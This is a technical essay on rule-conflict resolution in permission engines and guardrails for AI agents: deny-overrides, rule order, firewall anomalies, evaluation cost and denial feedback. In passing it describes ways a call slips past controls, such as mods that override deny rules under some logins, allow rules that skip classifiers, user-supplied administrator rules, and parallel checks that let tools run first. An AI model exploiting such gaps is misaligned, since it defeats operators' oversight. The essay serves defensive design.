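The main argument for letting denial win is that a careless grant then can't cancel a prohibition. IAM's block on reports held even after somebody granted access to them, whether or not that person knew about the block. This matters more for agents than for most software, because agents' lists of permissions grow during ordinary use. When a user of OpenCode chooses to always allow a command, the program saves a pattern that may be much broader than the command. Approving "git status --short" can save "git status \*", and some tools propose the pattern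 "\*", which matches everything. Under a pure last-match method, a saved approval at the end of the list could cancel every prohibition before it. OpenCode prevents this by never letting saved approvals override a configured denial. Its designers evidently trusted users to write exceptions deliberately but not to create them by clicking through prompts.

A rule that denies too much usually interrupts somebody, who can then complain or correct it, whereas a rule that allows too much may go unnoticed until the agent has done damage. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* (2026) describes a platform that controls agents with Cedar policies and whose policy editor takes this difference into account. A policy can refer to a group of actions, such as everything that counts as "get", and the group grows when Redpanda adds new types of resource. The editor won't save a permit for such a group unless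 the permit names one type of resource, because the grant would otherwise widen without anybody noticing. It accepts a forbid for the same group, on the grounds that a growing denial "widens in the safe direction".

People write broad prohibitions because they are short, but these also block legitimate work. In an example from Docker, a user blocks "sudo\*", which covers any command run with administrator rights, and an agent's configuration allows "sudo apt update", which refreshes the list of available software. The denial wins, so the agent cannot refresh the list. That may be the right result here, since a stranger may have written the agent's configuration. But the denial also wins if the user writes both rules and wants the exception.

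A developer in that position may delete the prohibition. In the git example, deleting rule 2 would make the documentation upload work but also open the main branch to the agent. A method that respected the exception would have been safer than the one that looked stricter. None of the documentation discussed here has data on how often this happens.

The usual reply is that an exception can go into the deny rule itself. Cedar has an "unless" clause for this. One of Redpanda's example policies forbids anyone to read agents tagged "itar", a reference to American controls on arms exports, unless the reader belongs to a group of US persons. Rule 2 of the git list would similarly deny "git push \*" unless the command is exactly "git push origin docs". That command then matches only allow rules, and all eight methods in the table permit it. Anyone reading the prohibition can see its exceptions without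 searching the rest of the list, and a careless allow rule elsewhere still cannot weaken it.

This reply has three practical limits.

First, the rule language must be able to express the exception. Codex rules match a command by its opening words, with alternatives allowed at each position, but cannot express exclusions. Claude Code's patterns allow wildcards but also lack exclusions. A Claude Code user can replace the deny rule with a script that blocks every upload except the one to the documentation, but reviewers then have to read a script instead of a one-line pattern.

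Rewriting a rule can also change more than its author intended. *Cedar* gives an example from the TinyTodo policies, where one policy permits any user to create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Somebody simplifies this by dropping the prohibition and excluding interns from the permit. Cedar's analysis tool, which can check whether two sets of policies allow the same requests, shows that the new version is too strict because Aaron, an intern, can no longer see his own lists. Excluding interns only from creating lists fixes this. A similar mistake in an exception to a deny rule would make the policy too loose. If the exception for "git push origin docs" covered every command beginning with those words, it would also allow the version ending in "--force", which can overwrite other people's work.

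Finally, exempting a request from a prohibition does not in itself permit it. Redpanda denies every request that no permit matches, so a US person exempt from the "itar" policy still needs a permit to read the agent. By contrast, an engine that allows requests by default lets the exempted call through unless another rule denies it.

Where exceptions are likely, a developer can often leave out the deny rule and rely on what AWS calls an implicit denial, in which a request is denied because no rule allows it. In the git example, the developer would replace allow "git \*" with separate allow rules for the harmless commands and the documentation upload, drop rule 2, and set the default to deny. Other uploads would then fail, and a later rule could allow one of them without a conflict. A careless allow rule could also let them through, so explicit denials are best kept for actions that should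 stay blocked whatever anyone allows later.

The same reasoning weakens the case for allow-overrides. Microsoft recommends that strategy to operators who start by denying everything and then grant exceptions, and its example begins with a rule named "deny_all". Allow rules need to override deny rules in that setup only because the starting point is itself a deny rule. If the operator makes denial the default verdict instead, the allow rules also work under deny-overrides. The operator can then add prohibitions that no allow rule can override, which isn't possible under allow-overrides because a broad allow rule overrides every prohibition it overlaps.

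OpenCode keeps exceptions and absolute prohibitions in separate places. Among its ordinary rules, the last matching rule wins, so users can write exceptions. After those rules and any saved approvals have produced a verdict, OpenCode checks a second set of rules, called policies, which can turn an allow or an ask into a denial but can never grant permission. The documentation's example policy blocks every command that begins with "sudo", even if a user reorders the ordinary rules or approves the command at a prompt.

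## When rule order changes the verdict

A list of deny rules gives the same verdict in any order if each rule only denies or passes, all rules receive the same input, no rule depends on another having run, and every rule returns a result. In most products, rules can do more, such as approve a call, send it to a person, rewrite it or make an exception to another rule, and the position of such a rule can matter.

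### Allow rules that end the check

The agent framework Agentick compares each tool's name with a list of allow and deny patterns, and the first match decides. If no pattern matches, Agentick runs a classifier, a function that the developer writes and that can deny the call based on its arguments. If neither step decides, the call goes ahead.

Agentick's sample list denies `file_delete` and every tool whose name begins with `exec_`, and allows `file_read` and `file_write`. Suppose a developer adds a classifier to stop the agent writing passwords into files. The classifier never runs on a file write, because the allow rule ends the evaluation first. Without that allow rule, the classifier would check every write, and harmless writes would still go through by default. Because this design permits calls by default, an allow rule only exempts a tool from the checks that follow.

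Anthropic's kit for building agents has the same problem. It runs the developer's own decision function last, so an allow rule can approve a tool call before that function can refuse it. The TypeScript version warns developers who allow a whole tool by name or switch on the mode that approves nearly everything, but not those who allow particular commands or load allow rules from a settings file. Anthropic recommends putting such checks in a hook, a script that runs before the rules and can deny a call even in the most permissive mode.

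Chainlink's *Policy Ordering and Composition* describes a similar problem in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A policy that guards a contract's function can reject a transaction, allow it, or pass it to the next policy, and evaluation ends at the first rejection or approval. In Chainlink's example, three policies guard token transfers: one checks identity credentials, one caps the amount, and one lets administrators through. If the administrators' policy comes first, an administrator can transfer any amount without credentials. If it comes last, an administrator must first pass the credential and amount checks.

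Chainlink prefers the second order and advises developers to place a bypass after the checks it is supposed to bypass. But a policy can't bypass a check that has already run. By default, Chainlink allows any transaction that reaches the end of the policy list, so a bypass placed last has no effect unless somebody changes that default. A useful bypass belongs after the checks that nobody may skip and before those that administrators may skip. With the order credentials, bypass, cap, an administrator would need credentials but could exceed the cap.

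Chainlink also adds new policies to the end of the chain by default. If the chain already ends with a bypass for administrators, a sanctions check added this way won't apply to them.

### Approval before denial

AgentShield's *Rules Reference* lists 39 built-in rules for checking agents' tool calls. The rules run in order of priority number, lowest first, and the first one to deny a call or escalate it to a person determines the verdict. An approval rule only escalates a call, but the person reviewing it might then permit it. Data protection rules have priorities from 10 to 19, and access control rules from 20 to 29.

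Suppose an agent tries to send a customer's email address to a website on the operator's list of forbidden domains. The rule on personal data matches first and sends the call to a person for approval. The rule on forbidden domains would have denied the call, but the engine stops before reaching it.

As with Joch's approval rule, the result depends on whether the engine resumes checking after an approval, which AgentShield's reference doesn't specify. If approval releases the call immediately, the address goes to a forbidden website with the approval of someone who may have considered only whether to share the address, because the prompt was about personal data.

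This doubt matters most for prohibitions that operators add themselves. AgentShield numbers its approval gates from 40 to 49 and custom rules from 50 upwards, so a custom denial always comes after the approval gates. To forbid a tool that one of those gates also covers, an operator would do better to reconfigure the built-in rule than to add a new one.

Frontegg, whose product controls agents' access to business software, lets a policy deny a call, demand further authentication or request approval. According to Frontegg's *Policies*, policies run in order and the first match determines the action. For example, one policy might demand further authentication for expense claims above $10, and another might deny all requests from untrusted network addresses. A $500 claim from an untrusted address matches both. If the authentication policy comes first, a user who passes the extra check presumably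 gets the claim through, but if the denial comes first, the claim fails without the extra check.

OpenClaw, an agent that plugins can extend, enforces a denial whether it comes before or after a request for approval. A lower-priority plugin can still block a call after a higher-priority one has requested approval.

AI Agent Assembly's *Protection and enforcement* describes an engine with seven stages in a fixed order. The first four can deny a call because of the time of day, the network address, the tool or the rate of calls. The fifth can require approval, which ends the sequence. The sixth looks for passwords and keys, and the seventh denies calls that exceed the budget. A call sent for approval has therefore passed the first four checks, but the budget check has not yet run. Moving the budget check before the approval stage would remove the risk of approving an over-budget call.

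### Rules that rewrite the call

The sixth stage in AI Agent Assembly replaces each password or key with a label naming the type of secret and always lets the call continue. A later rule against sending cloud access keys to outside hosts would not block the call, because the key would already be gone, as in the earlier example of an email containing a social security number.

The key stays secret in either order. But an agent that tries to send an access key to a stranger may be following instructions planted by an attacker, so the operator may want to stop the agent there rather than redact the key and let it continue.

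Let D be the set of calls that a deny rule blocks, and let f(c) be the call that results from rewriting call c. The position of the deny rule determines which version it tests:

denial before rewriting: block c if c ∈ D

denial after rewriting: block c if f(c) ∈ D

Redaction can stop a deny rule from matching a call, so checking the rule before redacting is stricter. Other rewrites can make a deny rule match a call it didn't match before. According to Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, hooks can inject credentials and redirect file paths. If a hook redirects a write from a temporary folder to a protected one, a deny rule that checked only the original path would let the write through.

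Neither order is always safer, so a cautious engine would test the call both before and after rewriting it, and block it if either version is in D. This causes some false alarms. For example, if a hook deliberately adds a credential to a request, a rule against sending credentials will block legitimate work.

When a file path goes through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), Claude Code checks both the requested path and its destination. According to Anthropic, a deny rule applies if either path matches, but an allow rule applies only if both match. A link inside an allowed project folder therefore can't give the agent access to a private key in a denied folder.

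### Exceptions inside a deny list

Claude Code's file patterns can express exclusions, unlike its shell command patterns. An entry that begins with "!" makes an exception to the entries before it. In an example from Anthropic, a deny list contains `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)`, so Claude Code blocks every file whose name ends in ".env" except those called "sample.env". If the second entry came first, it would have no effect, and Claude Code would block "sample.env" too.

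Let P be the files that the ordinary entry matches and N those that the "!" entry matches. Claude Code starts with an empty set of blocked files and goes down the list:

ordinary entry first: (∅ ∪ P) \ N = P \ N

exception first: (∅ \ N) ∪ P = P

A new line in the deny list can thus permit something, which is impossible in a list that contains only denials. A reviewer who sees a change only to the deny list can't assume that the policy has become stricter. Sorting the list can also change the result. A sort by character code puts "!" before "\*", so the exception in Anthropic's example would stop working.

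That mistake only blocks a harmless file, and Anthropic's other restrictions on these exceptions also mostly err toward blocking. For example, if a rule blocks everything in a folder called "secrets", a later exception for "secrets/public" doesn't reopen it. An exception also applies only to rules from its own source, so a project's settings file can't use "!" to cancel a prohibition set by an administrator.

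### Four anomalies from firewall research

Network firewall administrators dealt with interacting rules long before anyone wrote rules for agents. A firewall compares each packet, a small unit of network traffic, with an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. In *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) pointed out that a large network may have hundreds of rules, written by different administrators at different times, and classified the ways two rules can interfere with each other.

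The table lists four of their anomalies, restated for tool calls. M(r) is the set of calls that rule r matches, and rule r comes before rule s.

| Anomaly | Effects | Overlap | Example, in order | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Different | M(s) lies inside M(r) or equals it, so s never decides | Allow `git *`, deny `git push *` | Error |
| Generalization | Different | M(r) lies inside M(s), so r makes an exception to s | Deny `git push *`, allow `git *` | Warning |
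| Correlation | Different | Each matches some calls that the other matches and some that it doesn't | Allow `git * docs`, deny `git push *` | Warning |
| Redundancy | Same | Removing one of the rules changes no verdict | Allow `git *`, allow `git push origin docs` | Error |

Al-Shaer and colleagues use "shadowing" only when the two rules have opposite effects. They call a rule redundant when it can never decide the outcome because an earlier rule with the same effect covers it. They count redundancy as an error because it makes the firewall do unnecessary work.

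In the coding agent's list, rule 1 allows `git *`, rule 2 denies `git push *`, and rule 3 allows `git push origin docs`. Under first-match, rule 1 shadows rule 2, so pushes are never denied. Rule 3 is redundant because rule 1 already allows that push.

Moving rule 1 below the other two makes the prohibition take effect, but because rule 2 shadows rule 3, the engine now blocks the documentation upload as well. The rules work in the order 3, 2, 1. Rule 2 is then a generalization of rule 3, and rule 1 a generalization of rule 2. Both generalizations produce warnings, although the list does exactly what the developer wants. Al-Shaer and colleagues accept that administrators often write generalizations on purpose, to make exceptions. Someone therefore has to decide whether an overlap that a tool finds is a mistake.

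A simple test shows when swapping two neighbouring rules r and s matters under first-match. Let E be the set of calls that earlier rules match. The swap changes a verdict exactly when r and s have different effects and

(M(r) ∩ M(s)) \ E ≠ ∅

Swapping two rules can change a verdict only if the rules have different effects and at least one call reaches the pair and matches both. If no call matches both, neither rule can decide a call that the other would have decided. Three of the four anomalies need rules with different effects, so a list of only deny rules can contain only redundancy, which at most changes the reason the engine reports.

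Al-Shaer and colleagues built the Firewall Policy Advisor to find these anomalies automatically. It arranges the rules in a tree with one level for each field, such as the protocol or the source address, and looks for rules whose paths coincide. Before doing so, it splits overlapping ranges until any two values are equal, nested or separate. Command patterns with several wildcards are harder to split this way.

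Comparing rules in pairs also misses some shadowed rules. Suppose an agent has only two file tools, `file_read` and `file_write`, and a list allows each in a separate rule before denying `file_*`. The deny rule never takes effect, although neither allow rule alone covers both tools.

### Deliberate order in MetaPermit

Some designers rely on rule order to keep their rules short. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) describes an engine in which a language model answers five multiple-choice questions about each proposed call: whether the user wants an action at all, how clear the request is, how risky it is, how the tool relates to the user's goal, and whether the arguments fit the request. The engine then checks the answers against a fixed list of rules, and the first rule that matches determines the verdict.

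| Rule | Main condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asked for no action | Deny |
| 2 | The request is incomprehensible | Deny |
| 3 | The tool doesn't serve the user's goal | Deny |
| 4 | The arguments don't fit the request | Deny |
| 5 | The request is ambiguous and the risk high | Deny |
| 6 | The tool is helpful but not essential, and the risk is high | Deny |
| 7 | The risk is low | Allow |
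| 8 | The request is clear and the tool necessary | Allow |
| Default | Anything else | Deny |

Ma and colleagues don't argue for this order or test it against others, but their worked examples suggest a reason for it. They first wrote part of the policy in ordinary language: deny unintelligible requests, deny ambiguous requests that carry a high risk, and otherwise allow a call if the risk is low or the goal clear. The order of the rules expresses the "otherwise". The first six rules remove the worst cases before the engine reaches rule 7, so rule 7 doesn't need to include most of them.

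The policy is small enough to check every combination of answers. The five questions have 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2 possible answers, which makes 96 combinations. The six deny rules block 88 of these. Rule 7 allows six of the remaining eight, and rule 8 allows the other two. No valid combination reaches the default, so it applies only to invalid or incomplete answers.

Only rule 7's position affects the verdicts. As Ma and colleagues print it, the rule requires an action, low risk and fitting arguments, but does not check whether the request is clear or the tool is relevant. If it came first, the policy would allow 14 combinations instead of eight. Four of the additional six involve an incomprehensible request, and the other two involve an irrelevant tool. Moving rule 8 to the top would change nothing, because none of the six deny rules matches a combination that rule 8 allows.

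Reordering the first six rules among themselves does not affect any verdict, but it would change the feedback the agent receives, which can affect its work. In a test on 70 attacked tasks, agents that received a specific reason for a denial went on to complete the user's task in 50 per cent of the cases with a denial, compared with 32.5 per cent for agents that received a bare refusal.

The main results measure the system as a whole. Across 7,545 attacked tasks, MetaPermit cut the success rate of attacks on agents using the model Qwen3-235B from 26.5 per cent to zero, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 62.4 to 50.1 per cent. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues gave the model 95 malicious calls with text telling it which answers would get the calls permitted. The text lowered the risk rating in about 17 per cent of cases, but the model still judged the arguments unsuitable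 in all 95. Rule 7 requires suitable arguments, so it would have refused these calls even if it had been checked first, and the test therefore provides little evidence about whether the order is necessary.

### Rules from several owners

A rule's owner can matter as much as its position in a file. An administrator, a user and a project may each supply rules, and the engine has to determine whose take precedence. The table shows how four systems handle a call when an organisation's rules conflict with those set at a lower level, such as by a user or a team.

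| System | Organisation denies, user or team allows | Organisation allows, user or team denies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny | Deny |
| Gemini CLI | Deny | Allow |
| Microsoft's toolkit, by default | The higher priority number wins | The higher priority number wins |
| AI Agent Assembly | Deny | Deny |

In Claude Code, a deny rule in any settings file or on the command line overrides permissions granted at any other level. A user can therefore tighten an administrator's policy but not loosen it. When a user opens a project that someone else wrote, Claude Code doesn't apply the project's allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder. It applies the project's deny and ask rules without that agreement because they can only restrict the agent.

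A hook can block a call even if an allow rule permits it. But a hook's approval skips the usual prompt only if no deny or ask rule covers the call.

In Gemini CLI, a rule's source determines most of its rank. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* assigns base numbers of 1 to built-in rules, 2 to extensions, 4 to users and 5 to administrators. (Projects have 3, but their rules don't currently work.) The engine then adds the rule's own priority, which runs from 0 to 999:

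final priority = base + priority / 1000

The second term is always less than 1, so it can never move a rule into the next tier. An administrator's permission with the lowest possible priority scores 5.000 and overrides a user's denial with the highest, which scores 4.999. This stops users from weakening the organisation's policy, but it also stops a user with a sensitive project from forbidding something the administrator has allowed.

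A system like this also has to establish who the administrator is. Gemini CLI accepts extra administrator rules through a command-line option and ignores them only if the standard administrators' folder already contains policy files. If that folder has none, whoever starts the program can give their own rules the highest rank.

Microsoft's toolkit has no such tiers by default. An example from Microsoft loads rules from three folders, "global", "team-specific" and "agent-overrides", and sorts them into one list by priority. The folder names don't affect the order, so a team's permission with priority 200 beats a global denial with priority 100. The teams have to agree on who may use which priority numbers.

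An organisation can more safely put absolute prohibitions in a separate check, which the toolkit can run after the merged rules. This check has its own lists of allowed and denied tools. The denied list takes precedence, so no priority number set elsewhere can allow a tool on it.

AI Agent Assembly combines policies for the whole system, the organisation, the team and the individual agent by taking the most restrictive verdict. If several policies require approval and none denies, the engine uses the approval request from the narrowest level. Each request has its own reason and time limit, so an agent's policy can replace the organisation's reason and time limit but can't remove the approval requirement.

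### When a mod overrides a denial

Claude Code's rule that denials win has a documented exception for mods. Anthropic describes a mod as a plugin containing JavaScript functions that Claude Code calls within its own process. A mod can return its own decision on a tool call after the hooks have run. If the computer has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login, the mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses or a hook has blocked.

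With managed settings or one of those logins, the denial stands by default, but an organisation can change how mods interact with deny rules. In plan mode, where the agent explores a project before changing it, no user's mods can approve a file edit or any other call that isn't read-only.

Anthropic presumably regards installing a mod as a decision to trust its code. But someone who reads only the permission rules would not learn that a mod can override them, and whether it can may depend on how the user has logged in. Anthropic notes that a session running on an API key doesn't count as using a Team or Enterprise login, even if the computer has one stored. So if an installed mod approves a call on a computer without managed settings, an employee's deny rule can still block the call under the company login but no longer block it after a switch to an API key.

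## What stopping at the first denial saves and loses

A first-deny-wins engine saves time by skipping the rules after the first denial. Some orders let it skip more rules than others, and under the four conditions for order independence, a developer can order the deny rules for speed without changing any verdict. But the agent gets no reasons from the skipped rules, and the log has no results from them for that call.

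### The order that costs least

Suppose that rule i takes time c_i to check a call and denies it with probability q_i. The rule runs only if no earlier rule has denied the call, so the average checking time is

E = Σ c_i × P(no rule before i denies the call)

Babu, Motwani and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters*, use the same sum for filters that remove items from a stream of data. If the rules are independent, so that one rule's answer gives no information about another's, the probabilities multiply:

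E = c_1 + (1 − q_1)c_2 + (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)c_3 + …

To find the best order, take two neighbouring rules, A and B, and let s be the probability that a call gets as far as this pair. The average time spent on the pair is

A first: s[c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B]

B first: s[c_B + (1 − q_B)c_A]

Swapping the two has no effect on the rest of the list. Earlier rules have already run, and a call gets past both A and B with probability (1 − q_A)(1 − q_B) in either order. Putting A first is therefore at least as fast exactly when

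c_A / q_A ≤ c_B / q_B

In any list that breaks this condition, two neighbouring rules are in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the average. Repeating the swaps sorts the whole list by c/q, smallest first. This ratio is a rule's checking time per denial. A rule that never denies goes last.

Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026) prove the result this way in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, but the result is much older. Hellerstein and Stonebraker applied it to database queries in *Predicate Migration* (1993) and credited W. E. Smith's 1956 work on job scheduling. One of their test queries searched for satellite maps showing more than 1 per cent snow cover from a particular week and channel. Measuring the snow meant analysing an image, while the week and channel were quick to look up. Checking the week and channel first cut the query time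 from over 20 minutes to about three seconds.

### Why the saving is small when most calls pass

A guardrail engine is unlikely to gain that much, because it allows most of the calls it checks. For example, a hypothetical engine might have three independent checks.

| Check | Time | Share of calls it would deny | Time ÷ denial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | 0.1 ms | 1% | 10 ms |
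| Database lookup | 5 ms | 2% | 250 ms |
| Model-based classifier | 800 ms | 5% | 16,000 ms |

The table already lists the checks in the best order, which gives an average of

0.1 + 0.99 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.98 × 800 = 781.2 ms

The reverse order gives

800 + 0.95 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.1 = 804.8 ms

A developer who put the check with the most denials first would get the reverse order, which is the slowest. Paranjape and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulations with 50 filters, where sorting by rejection rate alone sometimes produced extreme costs. Sorting by cost alone was more stable but still not the best.

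About 92 per cent of calls are allowed, and each takes 805.1 ms in either order because it has to pass all three checks. Early stopping can shorten only the remaining 8 per cent, so it could never save more than about 63 ms per call on average. The best order saves 24 ms, or about 3 per cent, compared with running every check on every call. Most denied calls still have to wait for the classifier, because neither of the quicker checks would have stopped them.

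Rule order matters far more when an agent keeps proposing forbidden calls, perhaps because it is stuck in a loop or following an attacker's instructions. If the text pattern denied half of all calls, the best order would average 394.6 ms, while the reverse order would still take 804.8 ms. Sorting a list made up entirely of fixed checks like those in *NOMOS* saves no noticeable time, because those checks run in microseconds.

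To make ordinary calls faster, the developer has to speed up the classifier or run it less often. An allow rule that skips the classifier would reduce how often it runs, but could let through a call that the classifier would have denied.

### Overlapping checks and uncertain estimates

In practice, rules often deny some of the same calls. Suppose one rule looks for cloud access keys and another looks for any long random string. The second might deny many calls on its own, but it may deny very few after the first has denied the calls containing keys. Its position should therefore depend on how many of the remaining calls it denies, not on how many it would deny if it ran first.

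Babu and colleagues apply this principle by starting with the filter that removes the most items per unit of time. They choose each later filter the same way, counting only the items that are left. Finding the best order is NP-hard when filters are correlated, which means that no known method does it quickly for every long list. They prove that the time their order takes is within a small constant factor of the optimum.

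*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews research on the general version of this question, in which each test uses some resource and the tester wants to reach an answer using as little as possible. In that version, the best next test may depend on earlier results. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that builds a branching plan for such cases, including ones where the results are correlated. For a pure deny list, a fixed order can do as well as a branching plan, because checking continues only while every result has been "pass".

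The estimates may be wrong. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) describes the ordering of independent database filters as a solved problem only when each filter's exact processing requirements and pass rate are known. An agent's calls change with its tasks, so a rule's denial rate last month may not predict today's rate well. In the three-check example, however, rough figures are enough. Even if the classifier denied every call, its ratio would be 800 ms, well above the database lookup's 250 ms, so the lookup should come first.

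Ordering rules for speed can also make denial messages less useful. For example, sorting by c/q might put Hoop's common rules ahead of a database's own rules, which would hide the database's more specific message when both would deny a request.

### Running checks in parallel

An engine can also start all its checks at once and allow a call only after every check has passed it. This would cut the time for an allowed call from 805.1 ms to 800 ms in the three-check example, and from 2,400 ms to 800 ms with three classifiers that take 800 ms each.

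Running the checks in parallel gives the same verdict as running them in order if the checks are independent and the engine waits for all of them before allowing a call. The engine does more work, though, because it starts the classifier even on calls that the text pattern will deny. If it returns the first denial to arrive, the reported reason can also vary with network delays.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications, has an option to run checks in parallel. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* recommends it for independent checks that spend their time waiting for outside services. Checks that keep the processor busy may not benefit. NVIDIA also warns against parallel checking when a check rewrites the user's input, because the result may depend on which check finishes first. When checks run in sequence, the developer chooses the order.

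The risk is greater if the agent keeps working while the checks run. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has input guardrails that check the user's request. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which covers the JavaScript version, these start alongside the model by default, and the model may already have run tools by the time a guardrail rejects the request. Suppose a check takes two seconds, and after one second the model calls a tool that cancels an order. The request then fails the check and the SDK halts the run, but the order has already been cancelled.

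A developer can make an input guardrail finish before the model starts by setting `runInParallel` to false. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checking when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work". That work may be only an answer that gets discarded, but it could also be a tool call that cancels an order before the guardrail finishes. For agents whose tools have side effects, the parallel default seems to favour speed too much.

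OpenAI's toolkit also has tool guardrails, which run before each call to the tool they protect and can reject the call. These are closer to a guardrail engine, and OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the side effect. Tool guardrails apply to functions the developer has defined as tools, but not to the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer or applying patches to files.

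NVIDIA's experimental "speculative generation" feature is a safer way to overlap checking with the model's work. The model starts writing its answer while the input checks run, but the application holds the answer back until the checks finish. If the request fails a check, the application discards the answer and returns a refusal. In NVIDIA's example, 2 per cent of a service's requests are unsafe. The other 98 per cent no longer have to wait for the checks, provided that writing the answer takes longer than checking the request, but the text generated for the unsafe 2 per cent is wasted.

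This works because an application can throw away text that nobody has seen, but it can't undo sending an email or deleting a file. Even a tool that only fetches web pages may be unsafe to run early, because an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the URL.

### Reasons the agent doesn't see

A first-deny-wins engine reports one reason at a time, so a call that breaks three rules can be denied three times, and the model has to work out a new call after each denial.

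These extra turns can take more time than early stopping saves. In the three-check example, with the checks in the best order, a denied call takes 500 ms on average. Running the remaining checks to collect every reason would add about 305 ms. If each further attempt by the model takes three seconds, collecting the full list saves time overall when it prevents another attempt after at least about one in ten denials.

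How much stopping at the first denial saves depends on how agents respond to denials. *LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 278 runs per model under each of two conditions. In one, agents learned only that the denied call had not run. In the other, they received a list of the failed rules and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

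| Across all five models | Bare denial | Failed rules and a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The fuller message reduced repetition. After bare denials, one of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls attempting 141 different actions, an average of about 1.9 calls per action. With the fuller message, it made 144 blocked calls attempting 104 actions, or about 1.4 per action. Recoveries increased but remained rare, and the difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

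The largest model completed fewer tasks with the fuller message (71.2 per cent) than with the bare denial (75.9 per cent). The message probably didn't cause the drop, because 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only in the bare-denial condition involved no denial when it attempted them in the fuller-message condition. The simulated conversations vary from run to run, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

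Ma and colleagues' test of MetaPermit, described in the previous section, also found that agents completed more tasks after specific reasons than after bare refusals. But neither experiment compared giving agents only the first reason, as a first-deny-wins engine does, with giving them the full list. In *LEANGUARD*, some of the improvement may also have come from the hints rather than the list of rules.

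The system in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) is closer to an ordinary first-deny-wins engine. It runs four checks in order on an airline agent's calls and returns the reason from the first check that denies the call. With gpt-4o-mini, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent across 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of blocking a bad call from the effect of explaining the block, and they leave a comparison of specific and generic messages to future work. On one task, the agent failed all five attempts because it kept triggering the denial instead of finding a permitted plan.

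*Environment Steering* (2026) describes an engine that names the broken rule and also tells the model which data it should have used. For example, if an agent is about to disclose the wrong person's social security number, the engine tells it to use only the requested patient's record. The engine then checks the new call in full.

Another approach is to search automatically for a corrected call. *LEANGUARD* tries small changes to a denied call and proves that the policy permits the result. The search has to check every rule, because a change that satisfies the first failed rule may still break another. Of the 1,613 policy denials recorded in the experiment, only 252 came from the values of a call's arguments, and the search found a permitted change for 88 of these, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of the other denied calls lacked something no edit could supply, such as the customer's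 approval or an earlier step in the procedure. Knowing every reason for a denial would still help an agent plan those steps.

Telling the model less may also improve security. *KAIJU* (2026) favours a generic failure message because a model that sees why each call failed can learn where the limits are. The customer-service results in *LEANGUARD* don't address this, and its separate test under attack had no bare-denial condition for comparison. The risk of probing isn't a reason to stop checking early, because an operator can log the full list of reasons and send the model only a short refusal.

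### Undercounted rules

Early stopping also distorts the log, because the number of denials recorded for a check depends on which checks run before it. Suppose the invented engine receives the same 10,000 calls under both rule orders. The text pattern records about 100 denials when it runs first. In the reverse order it records only about 93, because the other two checks have already denied the rest.

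The distortion is small here because the checks are independent. It can be larger with rules like Hoop's samples, one against destructive database statements and one against taxpayer numbers. If an agent tries to delete 40 customers and identifies each by taxpayer number, the log shows 40 denials for destructive statements and none for taxpayer numbers. An operator might conclude that the second rule is useless and remove it. The deletions would still fail, but an agent could then use taxpayer numbers in other queries.

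The same problem can affect research on guardrails. Reddy and colleagues counted how often each of their checks denied a call. One check blocks any change to a record the agent hasn't read, so it overlaps with the others, which block particular kinds of change. They list this check last, and if it also ran last, its count would omit every call it would have denied if an earlier check hadn't denied it first.

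Babu and colleagues had to solve this problem because their method requires information about what later filters would do. When a filter removes an item, the system sometimes continues testing it and records which of the remaining filters would also have removed it. A guardrail engine could do the same with a random sample of denied calls, after sending the denial so that the agent doesn't have to wait. The sample would give fair estimates of how often each rule matches. It wouldn't help someone investigating a particular incident unless the engine had sampled that call.

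### Missed counts and duties

Some rules have side effects, such as updating a counter, that don't happen if an earlier rule denies the request. Suppose a rule counts uploads and blocks an agent after 20 in an hour. If an earlier rule denies uploads of payroll files, an agent can attempt 500 of them without adding to the count. If the counting rule comes first, the denied attempts count toward the limit, and an agent that reaches it can't upload harmless files either.

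The right position depends on whether the rule's author wants to limit attempts or completed uploads. The application can avoid the problem by keeping both counts outside the list of rules. It would record an attempt when a call arrives and an upload when it takes place, and the rules would only read the totals. A sample rule for ai-tool-guard similarly reads the number of failures from the conversation's record and requires a person's approval once a session has had three.

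An airline case in *NOMOS* shows why the definition of an attempt matters. A customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected the agent's data because of a formatting error. The agent silently tried again, and the engine blocked the second call because the first had used up the confirmation. Blocking the retry is inconvenient if the agent has only corrected the format, but it also prevents the agent from changing the booking and relying on the old confirmation. The agent passed the customer to a human colleague with a note naming the rule, so the colleague could see that the policy check, not the booking system, had stopped the retry.

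Stopping at the first denial can also skip actions attached to later rules, such as XACML's obligations. Suppose a rule denies uploads of payroll files and triggers a notice to the security team for each attempt. If an earlier rule denies all uploads to unknown websites, an agent's attempt to send a payroll file to one is blocked, but the security team isn't notified. If the notice matters, the operator should generate it separately from determining the verdict or make the engine evaluate every rule that has a notice attached.

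### Three designs that keep more information

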